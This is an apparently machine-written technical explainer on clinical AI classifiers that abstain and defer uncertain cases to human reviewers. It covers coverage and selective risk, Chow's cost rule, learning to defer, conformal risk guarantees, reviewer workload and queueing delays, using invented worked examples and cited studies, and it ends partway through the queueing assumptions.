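# Abstention thresholds and reviewer workload in clinical AI that defers to people

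## What it means for a clinical AI to abstain or defer

Many clinical AI systems are classifiers. They take in an image, such as a mammogram, a chest X-ray or a picture of a blood cell, and return a label such as "normal" or "suspicious", usually with a confidence score. Most label every case, but some abstain, meaning that they give no decision, when their confidence is too low. An abstention is called a deferral if the case then goes to a person to decide. That person, typically a radiologist or another clinician, is the reviewer.

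Abstention predates modern machine learning. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces its theory to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and researchers have since written about it as the "reject option", "selective prediction" and "learning with abstention". Abstaining is useful in borderline cases. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes a bone marrow cell to which a model gives a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a precursor B-cell. A system that must always answer would report "plasma cell", and the reader would have no way of knowing that the two probabilities were nearly equal. Abstaining lets the system pass the cell to someone who can look again.

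### Coverage, selective risk and the threshold

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions. A classifier predicts a label, and a selection function returns 1 if the system should use that label and 0 if it should abstain. In practice, the system nearly always uses the label if the confidence reaches some threshold and abstains otherwise.

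- Coverage = cases the model decides ÷ all cases
- Selective risk = errors on the cases the model decides ÷ cases the model decides

The deferral rate is one minus coverage if every abstention goes to a person. People can misread selective risk because its denominator includes only the cases the model decides. A selective risk of 1% at 50% coverage means the model's mistakes affect 0.5% of all patients.

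Suppose a model would get 80 of 1,000 scans wrong if it had to decide all of them (the numbers are invented). The scans are sorted by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest. Three thresholds would then work as follows.

| Threshold | Scans the model decides | Errors on those scans | Selective risk | Scans sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 0.90 | 750 | 21 | 2.8% | 250 |
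| 0.70 | 900 | 45 | 5.0% | 100 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. In this example, the risk is 1.0% at half coverage, 2.8% at three quarters, 5.0% at nine tenths and 8.0% at full coverage, where the model decides every case. The curve is steepest near full coverage, so the first deferrals remove the most errors per review. Deferring the 100 least confident scans removes 35 of the model's errors, or one for about every three scans reviewed. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 takes about six reviews for each further error removed, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes nearly sixteen.

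The share of cases a model can decide at a given error rate varies widely. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their method still decided 78.6% of the test images with a target error of 1%, and 96.0% with a target of 5%. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight fairly small open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on whether a brain MRI slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On slices from glioma patients, no threshold for any of the eight got the error down to 5% on any group of slices, even when the researchers picked the threshold after seeing the correct answers. At 10%, the best model could decide about a quarter of the slices and the others at most 2.5%.

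### Why calibration is not enough

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The invented model above behaves this way. The 250 scans with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 contain 16 errors, or 6.4%, which is within the 5% to 10% that the stated confidence implies. Calibration matters because people act on these probabilities. *Before the Clinic* (2025) points out that clinicians cannot set sensible thresholds for action if the predicted risks are systematically too high or too low.

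Better calibration mostly doesn't improve the risk-coverage curve, because the curve depends on how confidence ranks the cases. Suppose a hospital finds the model overconfident and rescales its scores, so that 0.90 becomes 0.80 and the other scores shift without changing order. If the hospital rescales the threshold the same way, the same 750 scans remain above it, including the same 21 errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with a perfect ranking that puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. With that ranking, a model that is right on 920 of 1,000 scans could decide 900 without error, whereas the model in the table makes 45 errors at the same coverage. Order-preserving recalibration closes almost none of this gap, and no method can close all of it, because some scans are inherently ambiguous.

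The MRI models ranked their cases badly. The one that did best at the 10% target gave an average confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it reported one that was not there, so no threshold can separate those two groups. The ranking can even be reversed. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) tested models that identify clinical conditions from intensive-care data and found high uncertainty on correct predictions and low uncertainty on wrong ones, especially for the rarer conditions. Deferring the "uncertain" cases then removes correct answers first, and performance gets worse as the model decides fewer cases. Each clinic should therefore check its own data for the upward slope in the example rather than assume it.

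### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Selective classification evaluates a system only on the cases the model keeps and does not specify what happens to the rest. A deferred scan still needs a decision, and the reviewer can get it wrong too.

In the earlier example, the model makes 35 errors on the 100 least confident scans. If the reviewer would misread 10 of those scans, deferral prevents 25 errors. If the scans are so poor that the reviewer would misread 40, deferral adds five errors and uses 100 readings. The selective risk is 5.0% in both cases.

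*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed a method called learning to defer. Older methods apply a fixed penalty to each abstention, whereas learning to defer penalizes the system for the mistake the person would make on that particular case. The paper's example is a model that detects melanoma but is weak on the non-pigmented kind. A model that considers only its own confidence will pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even weaker on non-pigmented melanoma, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable answer. If the doctor knows an illness well, the model should defer more readily than its own doubt would suggest. The paper also proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's expected error is the same on every case, though this is true of very few people.

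Recent formulations of learning to defer add a penalty for using the expert's time. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026), the best rule hands a case over when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least this penalty. Removing the expert's loss from the objective gives the older problem of abstention. A hospital can estimate a model's errors by running it on old scans, but learning to defer also requires an estimate of how well the hospital's reviewers do on each kind of case.

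### Four arrangements with similar names

People use "triages" and "hands over" to describe quite different AI workflows. Breast screening has the most developed vocabulary for them, partly because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so there is a lot of reading to save. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, sorts several of these workflows by what the software may do without a person.

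In decision referral, the AI decides the cases it is confident are normal or suspicious and defers the rest. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, using two thresholds on a single score. The AI labels an exam normal if its score is below the lower threshold and suspicious if it is above the upper one, and the radiologist decides the exams in between. Widening this middle range, the deferral band, sends more exams to the radiologist.

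A gate-keeper only clears normal cases. A person reads everything else, including the exams on which the model is certain that it sees disease. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes such a workflow for British hospitals, where software would report normal chest X-rays without human input. The only mistake a gate-keeper can make alone is to miss disease, so its trade-off is a blunt one. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), one cut-off removed 17% of mammograms from the reading pile along with 1% of the exams that contained cancer. A more ambitious cut-off removed 47% of the pile and 7% of the cancers. (A quarter of the exams in that dataset contained cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the workload figures would differ in a real programme.)

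Risk allocation changes how many people read a case. For example, the software might assign one radiologist to low-risk exams and two to high-risk ones. Strictly speaking, this involves no abstention, because the model never decides a case and its coverage is therefore zero. But in the randomised trial of this design that Sossavi and colleagues include, initial reads fell by 44%. That is a good reason not to use coverage as a measure of labour saved.

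Finally, the AI may reject an input as unreadable. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes ambiguous cases as those whose correct label is unclear, and novel cases as those in regions where the model had little or no training data. A badly blurred scan can be novel in this sense. It may need to be retaken more than it needs a second opinion, in which case the model has abstained but nobody has yet received a case to decide. An ordinary confidence threshold is a poor way to catch such a scan because, as Rabanser notes, the usual confidence score can be high on unrecognisable inputs. Systems that need to catch these inputs should have a separate check for them.

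### Workload in cases, reads and minutes

"The AI halves the workload" can mean at least three things: no person has to look at half of the cases, the number of reads (one person looking at one case once) falls by half, or clinicians spend half as many minutes on the work. The same system can reduce these three measures by very different amounts.

Even the number of cases is easy to misread, because the headline figure often describes only a subset. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (2024), the software could identify half of the normal chest X-rays at an acceptable threshold. Only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so the saving was about 15% of all X-rays.

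The number of reads depends on the staffing rule. If two radiologists read each deferred case, the 250 scans in the middle row of the table require 500 reads, plus a discussion whenever the two disagree. Reducing one kind of read can also increase another. Sossavi and colleagues describe simulations in which AI replaced one of the two initial readers and a human arbitrated when the AI and the remaining radiologist disagreed. This halved the number of initial reads, but the number of arbitrated cases rose by 270% in one study and by just over 300% in another.

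The share of cases a model handles can overstate the reading time it saves, because the cases a model finds easy tend to be quick for people too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) measured reading times in German screening centres. The software tagged 59.4% of exams in the AI-supported group as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on those and 67 seconds on the others, so the normal-tagged exams took up only about 46% of the reading time. The radiologists could see the tag, which may explain part of the difference. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (2023) helps separate the effect of the tag from the ease of the case, because for two months its radiologists read chest X-rays without seeing the AI's results. They still averaged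 13.1 seconds when the software had found nothing, against 18.4 seconds when it had found something. When the results were displayed, the average fell to 10.8 seconds for X-rays with no findings and barely changed for the rest. Easy cases are therefore faster to read even without a label, a reassuring label speeds them up further, and the cases deferred to reviewers take longer than average.

Reviewer workload also includes the work that follows a read. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that replacing one of the two readers in Norway's breast screening programme with AI would save about 3.3 of the 6.5 person-years that radiologists spend on initial reading, or 4.5% of those radiologists' total work. They allowed one minute for a read and an hour for examining a woman called back after a suspicious mammogram, so one extra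 recall takes as much time as sixty reads. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the added assessments would take more time than the change saved.

A clinic considering such a system therefore needs to know how much error to expect at a given coverage on its own patients, including after distribution shift, when incoming cases no longer resemble those the developers used. It then has to choose a threshold based on the harm from errors and on review capacity, the number of deferred cases that reviewers can finish in a given time. If deferrals exceed that capacity, a backlog builds. The clinic should also ask whether someone could mount an availability attack by submitting cases crafted to make the model abstain until reviewers can no longer keep up.

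## Theory of the threshold when reviewers are always available

If a reviewer is free whenever a case arrives, deferring one case has no effect on any other, so the system can decide each case separately. The best threshold then depends only on the harm a mistake causes, the burden of a review, and the chances that the model and the reviewer are wrong.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the basic rule in a 1970 paper. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1, a correct answer a loss of 0 and a review a loss of c, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Let e be the probability that the model's answer on a particular case is wrong. The expected loss is then e if the system decides the case and c if it defers. Deferring therefore has the lower expected loss whenever e > c, or equivalently whenever the model's confidence, 1 − e, is below 1 − c. When e equals c, both choices have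 the same expected loss, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Because the cases don't affect one another, applying this rule to each one also minimizes the total expected loss.

With only two possible labels, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so predicting it carries at most a 0.5 chance of error. A review is therefore never worthwhile if its burden is weighted at more than half the harm of an error.

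For the invented scans in the previous section, a review cost of 0.10 gives a threshold of 0.90. At that threshold, the model makes 21 errors and the reviewer reads 250 scans, for a total cost of 21 + 25 = 46. The total cost is 55 at each of the other two thresholds in that table, 0.95 and 0.70, and 80 if the model defers nothing.

The value of c limits the risk of error on each scan the model decides. It is easy to confuse this with a limit on selective risk, which is the average over those scans. At a threshold of 0.90 the selective risk is 2.8%, but the model is wrong on almost one in ten of the least confident scans it still decides. Someone who read c = 0.10 as "keep the selective risk under 10%" would defer nothing, since the risk is only 8% at full coverage.

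### Missed disease and false alarms

A missed cancer and a false alarm rarely cost the same. Let M be the cost of missing disease, F the cost of a false alarm and r the cost of a review, and let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. The system now has three options:

- Calling the case normal has an expected cost of p × M.
- Calling it suspicious has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F.
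- Deferring it costs r.

Labelling a case "normal" has a lower expected loss than a review when p < r/M, and labelling it "suspicious" has a lower expected loss than a review when p > 1 − r/F. The cases in between form the deferral band, which exists only if r < MF/(M + F). Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives these thresholds and this condition.

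Suppose the loss is M = 2,000 for a missed disease, F = 200 for a false alarm and 20 for a review. The system then clears patients whose probability of disease is below 1%, flags those above 90% and defers the rest. Deferring remains worthwhile for some patients until the loss per review reaches about 182. Above that, the system defers no patients and uses a single cut-off at F/(M + F), or about 9%.

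Each threshold depends on only one of the two error costs. If the cost of a missed disease doubles to 4,000, the lower threshold falls to 0.5% and the upper one stays at 90%. A programme that never lets software raise an alarm alone in effect treats F, the cost of a false alarm, as infinite. The upper threshold then rises to 100% and the software can only clear cases, which is the gate-keeper arrangement.

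*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes a similar band built from two classifiers. Developers train the first with a heavy penalty for missed disease, so that its "normal" can be trusted, and the second with a heavy penalty for false alarms, so that its "suspicious" can be trusted. A case goes to review when the first classifier calls it suspicious and the second calls it normal. If the classifiers are trained separately, their boundaries can cross, and the first then calls some cases normal that the second calls suspicious. Using two cut-offs on a single score avoids this problem.

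### A reviewer who can be wrong

Let h be the probability that the reviewer would get this particular case wrong, and for simplicity let every error cost the same amount, L. Deciding the case then has an expected cost of e × L, and deferring it costs r + h × L. The system should defer when

e × L > r + h × L, or equivalently e > h + r/L.

Suppose an error costs 2,000, a review costs 20 and the reviewer errs on 4% of such cases. Deferring then has an expected cost of 20 + 0.04 × 2,000 = 100. The model's expected error cost reaches 100 when its chance of error is 100/2,000, or 5%, so the rule is to defer above 5%. With a perfect reviewer, the cut-off would be 1%.

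A clinic that set its threshold at 1% because it overlooked reviewer error would send people many cases that would be better left to the model. When the model has a 3% chance of error, the expected loss is 60 if it decides and 100 if it defers. Even if reviews were free, the threshold would not fall below 4%, because below that point the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the model.

Because the reviewer's error rate differs from case to case, as in the earlier melanoma example, the best rule may not be a threshold on the model's confidence. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of error on one scan and the reviewer has a 12% chance. Deciding costs 200 and deferring costs 260, so the model should decide. On another scan, the model has a 6% chance of error and the reviewer has a 1% chance. Deciding costs 120 and deferring costs 40, so the model should defer even though it is more confident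 about this scan. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that comparing the two costs for each case is optimal when errors are the only cost, and they allow for an additional cost per review that may vary by case.

The same reasoning applies to the deferral band. Hu's general formula allows a review to cost more for a diseased patient than for a healthy one, so it can account for the reviewer's own mistakes. If the costs stay at 2,000, 200 and 20, and the reviewer misses 4% of diseased patients and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy ones, a review costs 20 + 80 = 100 for a diseased patient and 20 + 10 = 30 for a healthy one. The band then shrinks from 1%–90% to about 1.6%–63%. Most of the change is at the top, where most patients have the disease and a fallible reviewer will sometimes overrule a correct alarm.

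### Choosing a maximum error rate instead

All of these rules require a judgment of how bad an error is relative to a review. Franc and colleagues note that the two may be measured in different physical units, and there is no obvious way to convert a missed cancer into minutes of a radiologist's time. The usual solution is to set a maximum selective risk, say 5%, and maximize coverage within that limit.

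Franc and colleagues proved that the best solution has the same form as Chow's: the system decides every case whose expected loss is below some threshold and defers every case above it. If many cases fall exactly on the threshold, the system may have to decide some of them, chosen at random, to use up the permitted risk exactly. The choice between penalties and a target therefore changes only the threshold, not the order in which cases are deferred.

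The choice of threshold still matters. In the invented example, a 5% target risk leads to a threshold of 0.70. The model then decides some scans with an almost 30% chance of error, because the easy scans lower its average error rate. By Chow's rule, 0.70 is the right threshold only if a review costs 30% as much as an error. A clinic that chooses a target risk therefore also sets the cost of a review relative to an error, and it should work out what that cost is.

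A target also makes the treatment of hard cases depend on how many easy ones arrive with them. Suppose the hospital adds 1,000 straightforward scans on which the model makes no mistakes. The model now makes 80 errors in 2,000 scans, or 4%, so it meets the 5% target without deferring anything. The 100 scans that used to go to a reviewer are no easier than before, but the model now decides them. Chow's rule would still defer them. This is a drawback in screening, where most people are healthy and many exams are easy.

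### Guarantees from a limited sample

A hospital can only estimate selective risk from old cases with known answers. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that appears to meet the target, it will tend to pick one that was lucky on that sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a procedure in 2017 that allows for this. The user supplies a trained model, a target risk, a set of labelled cases and a tolerated probability δ that the guarantee fails. The procedure then works as follows:

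1. Sort the labelled cases by the model's confidence.
2. Take a threshold in the middle of the list and count the model's errors among the cases above it.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the rate at which so few errors, or fewer, would occur with only a small fixed probability.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold and so a higher coverage. Otherwise try a higher threshold. Repeat, halving the range each time.

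With 1,000 cases, the search takes ten steps. The small probability in step 3 is δ divided by the number of steps, so the chance that any of the ten bounds fails stays below δ.

In the invented example with δ = 5%, the 750 scans above 0.90 contain 21 errors, and the upper bound on their error rate is about 4.7%, which meets a 5% target. The 900 scans above 0.70 do not meet it, because their observed error rate is already 5.0% and the bound must be higher. The guarantee requires up to 150 extra reviews per 1,000 scans, depending on which thresholds in between would pass. Low targets need a lot of data. To guarantee a 1% error rate with the same settings, the model would have to decide at least 528 of the labelled scans without a mistake. With δ = 0.1%, the level Geifman and El-Yaniv used, it would have to decide at least 917.

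Their own samples were larger. They set thresholds for CIFAR-10 on about 5,000 images and checked them on another 5,000, and the error on the second set never exceeded the bound. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they could guarantee a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the model's top five guesses.

The procedure assumes that the labelled cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same population, and that the labelled cases were not used to train the model. The confidence scores need not be calibrated. A poor score reduces coverage but leaves the bound valid. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet: the network's highest output probability, and a measure of how much its answer varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. When only the network's top answer counted,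 the error at 60% coverage was 10% with the output probability and more than 20% with the other score.

#### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different guarantee with a simpler calculation. Suppose each case has a loss of 1 if the model decides it and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Given n labelled cases, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

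(errors on the labelled cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted expected loss. The added 1 treats the next patient in advance as an error. With 1,000 scans and α = 2.5%, the rule allows up to 24 errors, so the threshold of 0.90 passes with 21 and the threshold of 0.70 fails with 45.

The proof requires three conditions. First, the labelled cases and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Second, the loss must have a known maximum. Third, making the system more cautious must never increase the loss on any case, and some setting must be cautious enough to meet the limit.

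The resulting guarantee holds on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expectation covers both the next case and the random choice of labelled cases. A particular hospital's threshold can therefore fail to keep within the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to finding polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound gives a hospital more assurance about the threshold it installs, but leads to more deferrals.

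The loss in the example also counts errors per patient seen, whereas selective risk counts them per case decided. Selective risk breaks the third condition because it can rise when the model decides fewer cases. If a model makes 5 errors on 500 scans and a higher threshold then removes 10 scans it read correctly, the selective risk rises from 1.00% to 1.02%. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that when greater caution can increase the loss, their method may fail by almost any amount.

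*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) covers selective risk by giving each case a loss of 0 if the model decides it correctly, 1 if it decides it wrongly and α if it abstains. The average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. The guaranteed limit is then α plus a correction that depends on how far the threshold moves when one labelled case is removed. If confidence ranks the cases well, the threshold hardly moves and the correction is small. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a 10% error limit, the estimated correction was 0.006, and applying it raised accuracy from just under 90% to just over. The correction was estimated by resampling the labelled images, a method not yet supported by a proof. The correction can be large when the error rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking, because adding or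 removing one case can then shift the threshold a long way. This could happen with a model like the MRI one in the previous section, which was as confident when wrong as when right.

Some systems apply a conformal method only to the cases the model has accepted, for example to give a short list of possible diagnoses for each. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, point out that this selection can break exchangeability, because the old cases helped set the threshold they passed and the new case did not. Their exact method recomputes the threshold with each new case included. They also propose a faster version that reuses one threshold and was slightly more conservative in their experiments.

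### Learning the rule from reviewers' decisions

None of these guarantees involves the reviewer's accuracy, which the rule for a fallible reviewer needs. Learning to defer estimates the comparison from records that contain the input, the correct label and the reviewer's answer. The deferral loss on each record is:

- if the system decides: 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right;
- if the system defers: 1 if the reviewer is wrong and 0 if right, plus the review cost c.

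Developers can't directly train a network to minimize the average deferral loss. Neural networks learn through small adjustments to their weights, each meant to reduce the loss a little. The deferral loss jumps between fixed values, so a small adjustment usually changes neither the decisions nor the loss. Developers instead minimize a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

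Mozannar and Sontag showed that the loss Madras and colleagues had used is not consistent. Their replacement adds a "defer" output to the model's ordinary labels, and the outputs are positive shares that add up to 1. Training rewards a larger share for the correct label on every record, and also for "defer" on records where the reviewer was right. When the loss is at its minimum, the shares are proportional to the label probabilities and, for "defer", the reviewer's accuracy. If the best label has a probability of 90% and the reviewer is right 96% of the time, the label gets 0.90/1.96 = 0.46 and "defer" gets 0.96/1.96 = 0.49. The system picks the output with the largest share, so it defers, as the exact rule would.

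Real models cannot represent every function, so consistency in this sense guarantees nothing about them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe the work on this problem. In 2023 Mozannar and other researchers showed that the existing surrogates could miss a perfect solution even when the family of models contained one. Surrogates that always find such a solution are called realizable H-consistent, where H is the family of models. In 2024 Mao and colleagues proved that a surrogate for a single expert could have both this property and ordinary consistency, and in their 2025 paper they construct realizable H-consistent surrogates for several experts.

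Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give a bound for a standard surrogate in which each expert has a known fee. If the largest possible cost is 1 and the surrogate is within u of its minimum, the system's expected cost is within 2√u of the best achievable. For the bound to guarantee an expected cost within 0.01 of the best, training must bring the surrogate within 0.000025 of its minimum. This is a worst case, and actual results may be much better, but the bound alone gives little assurance to a hospital with a few thousand records.

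Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that even a consistent surrogate can train badly when several reviewers are available. When Mozannar and Sontag's loss is extended to several experts, a record's weight grows with the number of experts who got it right. A record that five reviewers all read correctly has six times the weight of one that they all misread, so training concentrates on cases where the model's help matters least. An earlier fix rewards only one correct expert per record, which can lower the score of a rare specialist who was also right. Montreuil and colleagues propose separate outputs for the diagnosis and for each expert's accuracy. In controlled comparisons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this did better than the extended loss in all 36 matched runs. None of the paper's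 four real datasets is clinical.

### Training together or adding the rule later

Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can specialize in what the reviewer does poorly. They illustrate this with an invented population of two groups. The reviewer is perfect on the larger group. The model can only separate the classes with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups. A model trained alone fits a compromise line that does badly on both. With joint training, the system sends the larger group to the reviewer and the model fits its line to the smaller one. Adding a deferral rule after training the model alone could not achieve this, because the model would not have learned to classify the smaller group well.

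The alternative, two-stage training, keeps the model fixed and learns only when to defer. CoDoC, a deferral system discussed with the tests on stored clinical records, works this way. The theory then guarantees good use of that model, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether a different model would have suited the reviewers better. Mozannar and Sontag expect joint training to help most when data or model capacity is limited. A large model that already does well on both groups would gain less from specializing.

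The two-stage approach looks more practical for most hospitals. A hospital can rarely retrain a diagnostic model it has bought, but it can fit a deferral rule to its own readers and refit the rule when the staff change. Joint training also makes the hospital more dependent on its reviewer, a drawback the theory leaves out. In the two-group example, the specialized model is of little use on the larger group, so if the reviewer leaves or falls behind, the hospital has no adequate fallback for most of its patients.

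### How well the premises hold in a clinic

**Calibrated probabilities.** Under a cost rule, recalibration can matter a great deal even when it keeps the cases in the same order, because the threshold is set from costs rather than observed errors. If a model's estimated chance of error is 3% on cases where the true chance is 7%, the system applies the 5% cut-off derived above and decides those cases itself, at an expected cost of 140 each, when a review would have cost 100.

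*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires the system to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. This is somewhat weaker than the requirement in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), which objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If the cut-off is 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A clinic can therefore concentrate on checking calibration near its thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure does not need accurate probabilities because it measures errors directly.

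**Known costs.** *MOBA* (2019) notes that the full cost model requires a cost for correct decisions, for each kind of error and for rejection. The fallible-reviewer rule is fairly insensitive to some of these. In the example, the threshold is 4% + 20/L, where 4% is the reviewer's error rate and L is the cost of an error. If L is 1,000 instead of 2,000, the threshold moves from 5% to 6%, and if it is 4,000, the threshold moves to 4.5%. A mistake in estimating the reviewer's error rate shifts the threshold by the same amount, so if the true rate is 8%, the threshold should be 9%. A clinic with limited time would do better to measure how its reviewers perform on the cases likely to be deferred than to debate the cost of a missed diagnosis. The reviewers' overall accuracy is a poor substitute, since deferred cases tend to be harder.

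**Stable data.** The sample-based guarantees all assume that future patients resemble the labelled ones. A new scanner or a change in referrals can break this assumption. Tests on stored records can examine how deferral systems fail under such distribution shift. In use, the failure is hard to notice because selective risk counts errors on the cases the model doesn't defer, and no one reads those. A clinic can audit a random sample of them, but a small audit can miss a rise in the error rate. If the model's error rate is 1%, a check of 50 cases finds no errors about 61% of the time. If the rate has tripled to 3%, the check still finds none about 22% of the time.

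Both the cost rule and learning to defer assume that the number of deferrals doesn't affect the reviewer's chance of error on a case. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns that chance from past decisions, which the reviewer may have made under a different workload and with a different mix of cases. If accuracy falls as deferrals rise, each deferral has a cost that the formula leaves out. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 deferred cases, and one more would raise the chance of error on each of them by a hundredth of a percentage point. The added expected cost is 100 × 0.0001 × 2,000 = 20, the same as the cost of the review itself. Including it raises the threshold from 5% to 6%. The right threshold then depends on how many other cases are waiting, so the system can no longer treat each case separately.

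## Theory of the threshold when reviewer time is limited

Every deferral takes reviewer time that could have gone to another patient. The simplest way to account for this is to fix the number of reviews in advance and choose which cases get them.

### A fixed budget of reviews

In the running example, an error costs 2,000, a review costs 20 and the reviewer errs on 4% of cases, so the system should defer every case on which the model has more than a 5% chance of error. Suppose 14% of a hospital's cases are above this cut-off, but its reviewers have time for only 8% of all cases. A review saves more when the model is more likely to be wrong, so the riskiest 8% should go to the reviewers. If those are the cases with more than a 9% chance of error, the cut-off rises from 5% to 9%. The model then decides the 6% of cases in between, although a review of any of them would save more than it costs.

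If the hospital had time for one more review, it would review a case just below the new cut-off. Leaving that case to the model has an expected cost of 0.09 × 2,000 = 180, and deferring it costs 20 + 0.04 × 2,000 = 100, so the extra review would save 80. Economists call this the shadow price of the constraint, the amount by which total cost would fall if the limit rose by one. Adding it to the cost of every review gives 20 + 80 = 100, and the rule for a fallible reviewer is then to defer above 4% + 100/2,000 = 9%, which is the new cut-off. A hospital can therefore enforce a budget by using the same rule as before with a higher review cost.

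The price of a review slot also helps with staffing decisions. Overtime is worth paying for if an extra read costs less than 100 in total. Each added slot goes to a less risky case, so the price falls as the hospital adds slots and reaches zero once reviewers can take 14% of cases. If the chances of error in the 6% of cases between current capacity and that level are spread evenly from 5% to 9%, reviewing those cases would be worth 40 each on average. The shortage of 60 reviews per 1,000 cases then costs 2,400, slightly more than the cost of one error.

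If the reviewer's accuracy varies from case to case, the hospital should rank cases by how much a review is expected to save rather than by the model's chance of error. If reading times also vary, it should rank them by expected saving per minute. For example, a four-minute read that saves 160 saves 40 per minute, so it should come after a one-minute read that saves 90.

In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) proved that when any number of people and models have fixed shares of the work, the best assignment gives each of them a constant, subtracts it from their expected accuracy on the case, and picks whoever has the highest result. With one model and one reviewer who takes 8% of cases, the reviewer gets the 8% on which their advantage over the model is largest. The theorem fixes each share exactly, so a reviewer with a 20%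 share would get 20% of the cases even if only 14% were worth a review. A hospital that only wants an upper limit should set the constant for reviewers to zero whenever they have time to spare.

An 8% budget is also only an average. Out of 100 cases, typically 5 to 11 would be above the 9% cut-off. A hospital could fill its slots exactly by collecting a day's cases and deferring the riskiest 8%, but then no patient would get a decision until the end of the day. Wu and colleagues tested this trade-off on bank marketing records with two models sharing the work. Assigning cases 100 at a time gave slightly fewer errors than assigning them one by one, but very large batches did worse because the system had to wait longer to learn from its results. Most clinics can't hold every case for a day, so they defer cases as they arrive, and the deferred cases wait in a list.

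### When deferred cases have to wait

Suppose 100 cases arrive each hour and the reviewers can together finish 12 deferred cases an hour. In the simplest queue model, the average time from deferral to decision, in hours, is

1 ÷ (12 − deferrals per hour).

| Deferral rate | Average backlog | Average time to a decision | Delay added by one more deferral, summed over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 cases | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
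| 11% | 11 cases | 60 minutes | 12 hours |
| 11.5% | 23 cases | 120 minutes | 48 hours |
| 12% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit | – |

Raising the deferral rate from 11% to 11.5% gives one more patient a review every two hours but doubles the delay for everyone on the list. At 12%, reviewers receive, on average, exactly as many cases as they can finish, yet the backlog still grows without limit because they can't recover the time they spend idle when few cases arrive and have no spare capacity to clear the excess when many do. Above 12%, the backlog also grows at a steady average rate, which is one case an hour at 13%. At the 8% budget in the earlier example, these reviewers would have plenty of spare capacity, and decisions would take an average of 15 minutes.

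The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Deferrals arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reads and a few long ones.
- The team works through a single list in order of arrival, like one fast reviewer.
- The process has run long enough to settle down.
- Reviewers neither speed up nor make more mistakes as the list grows.

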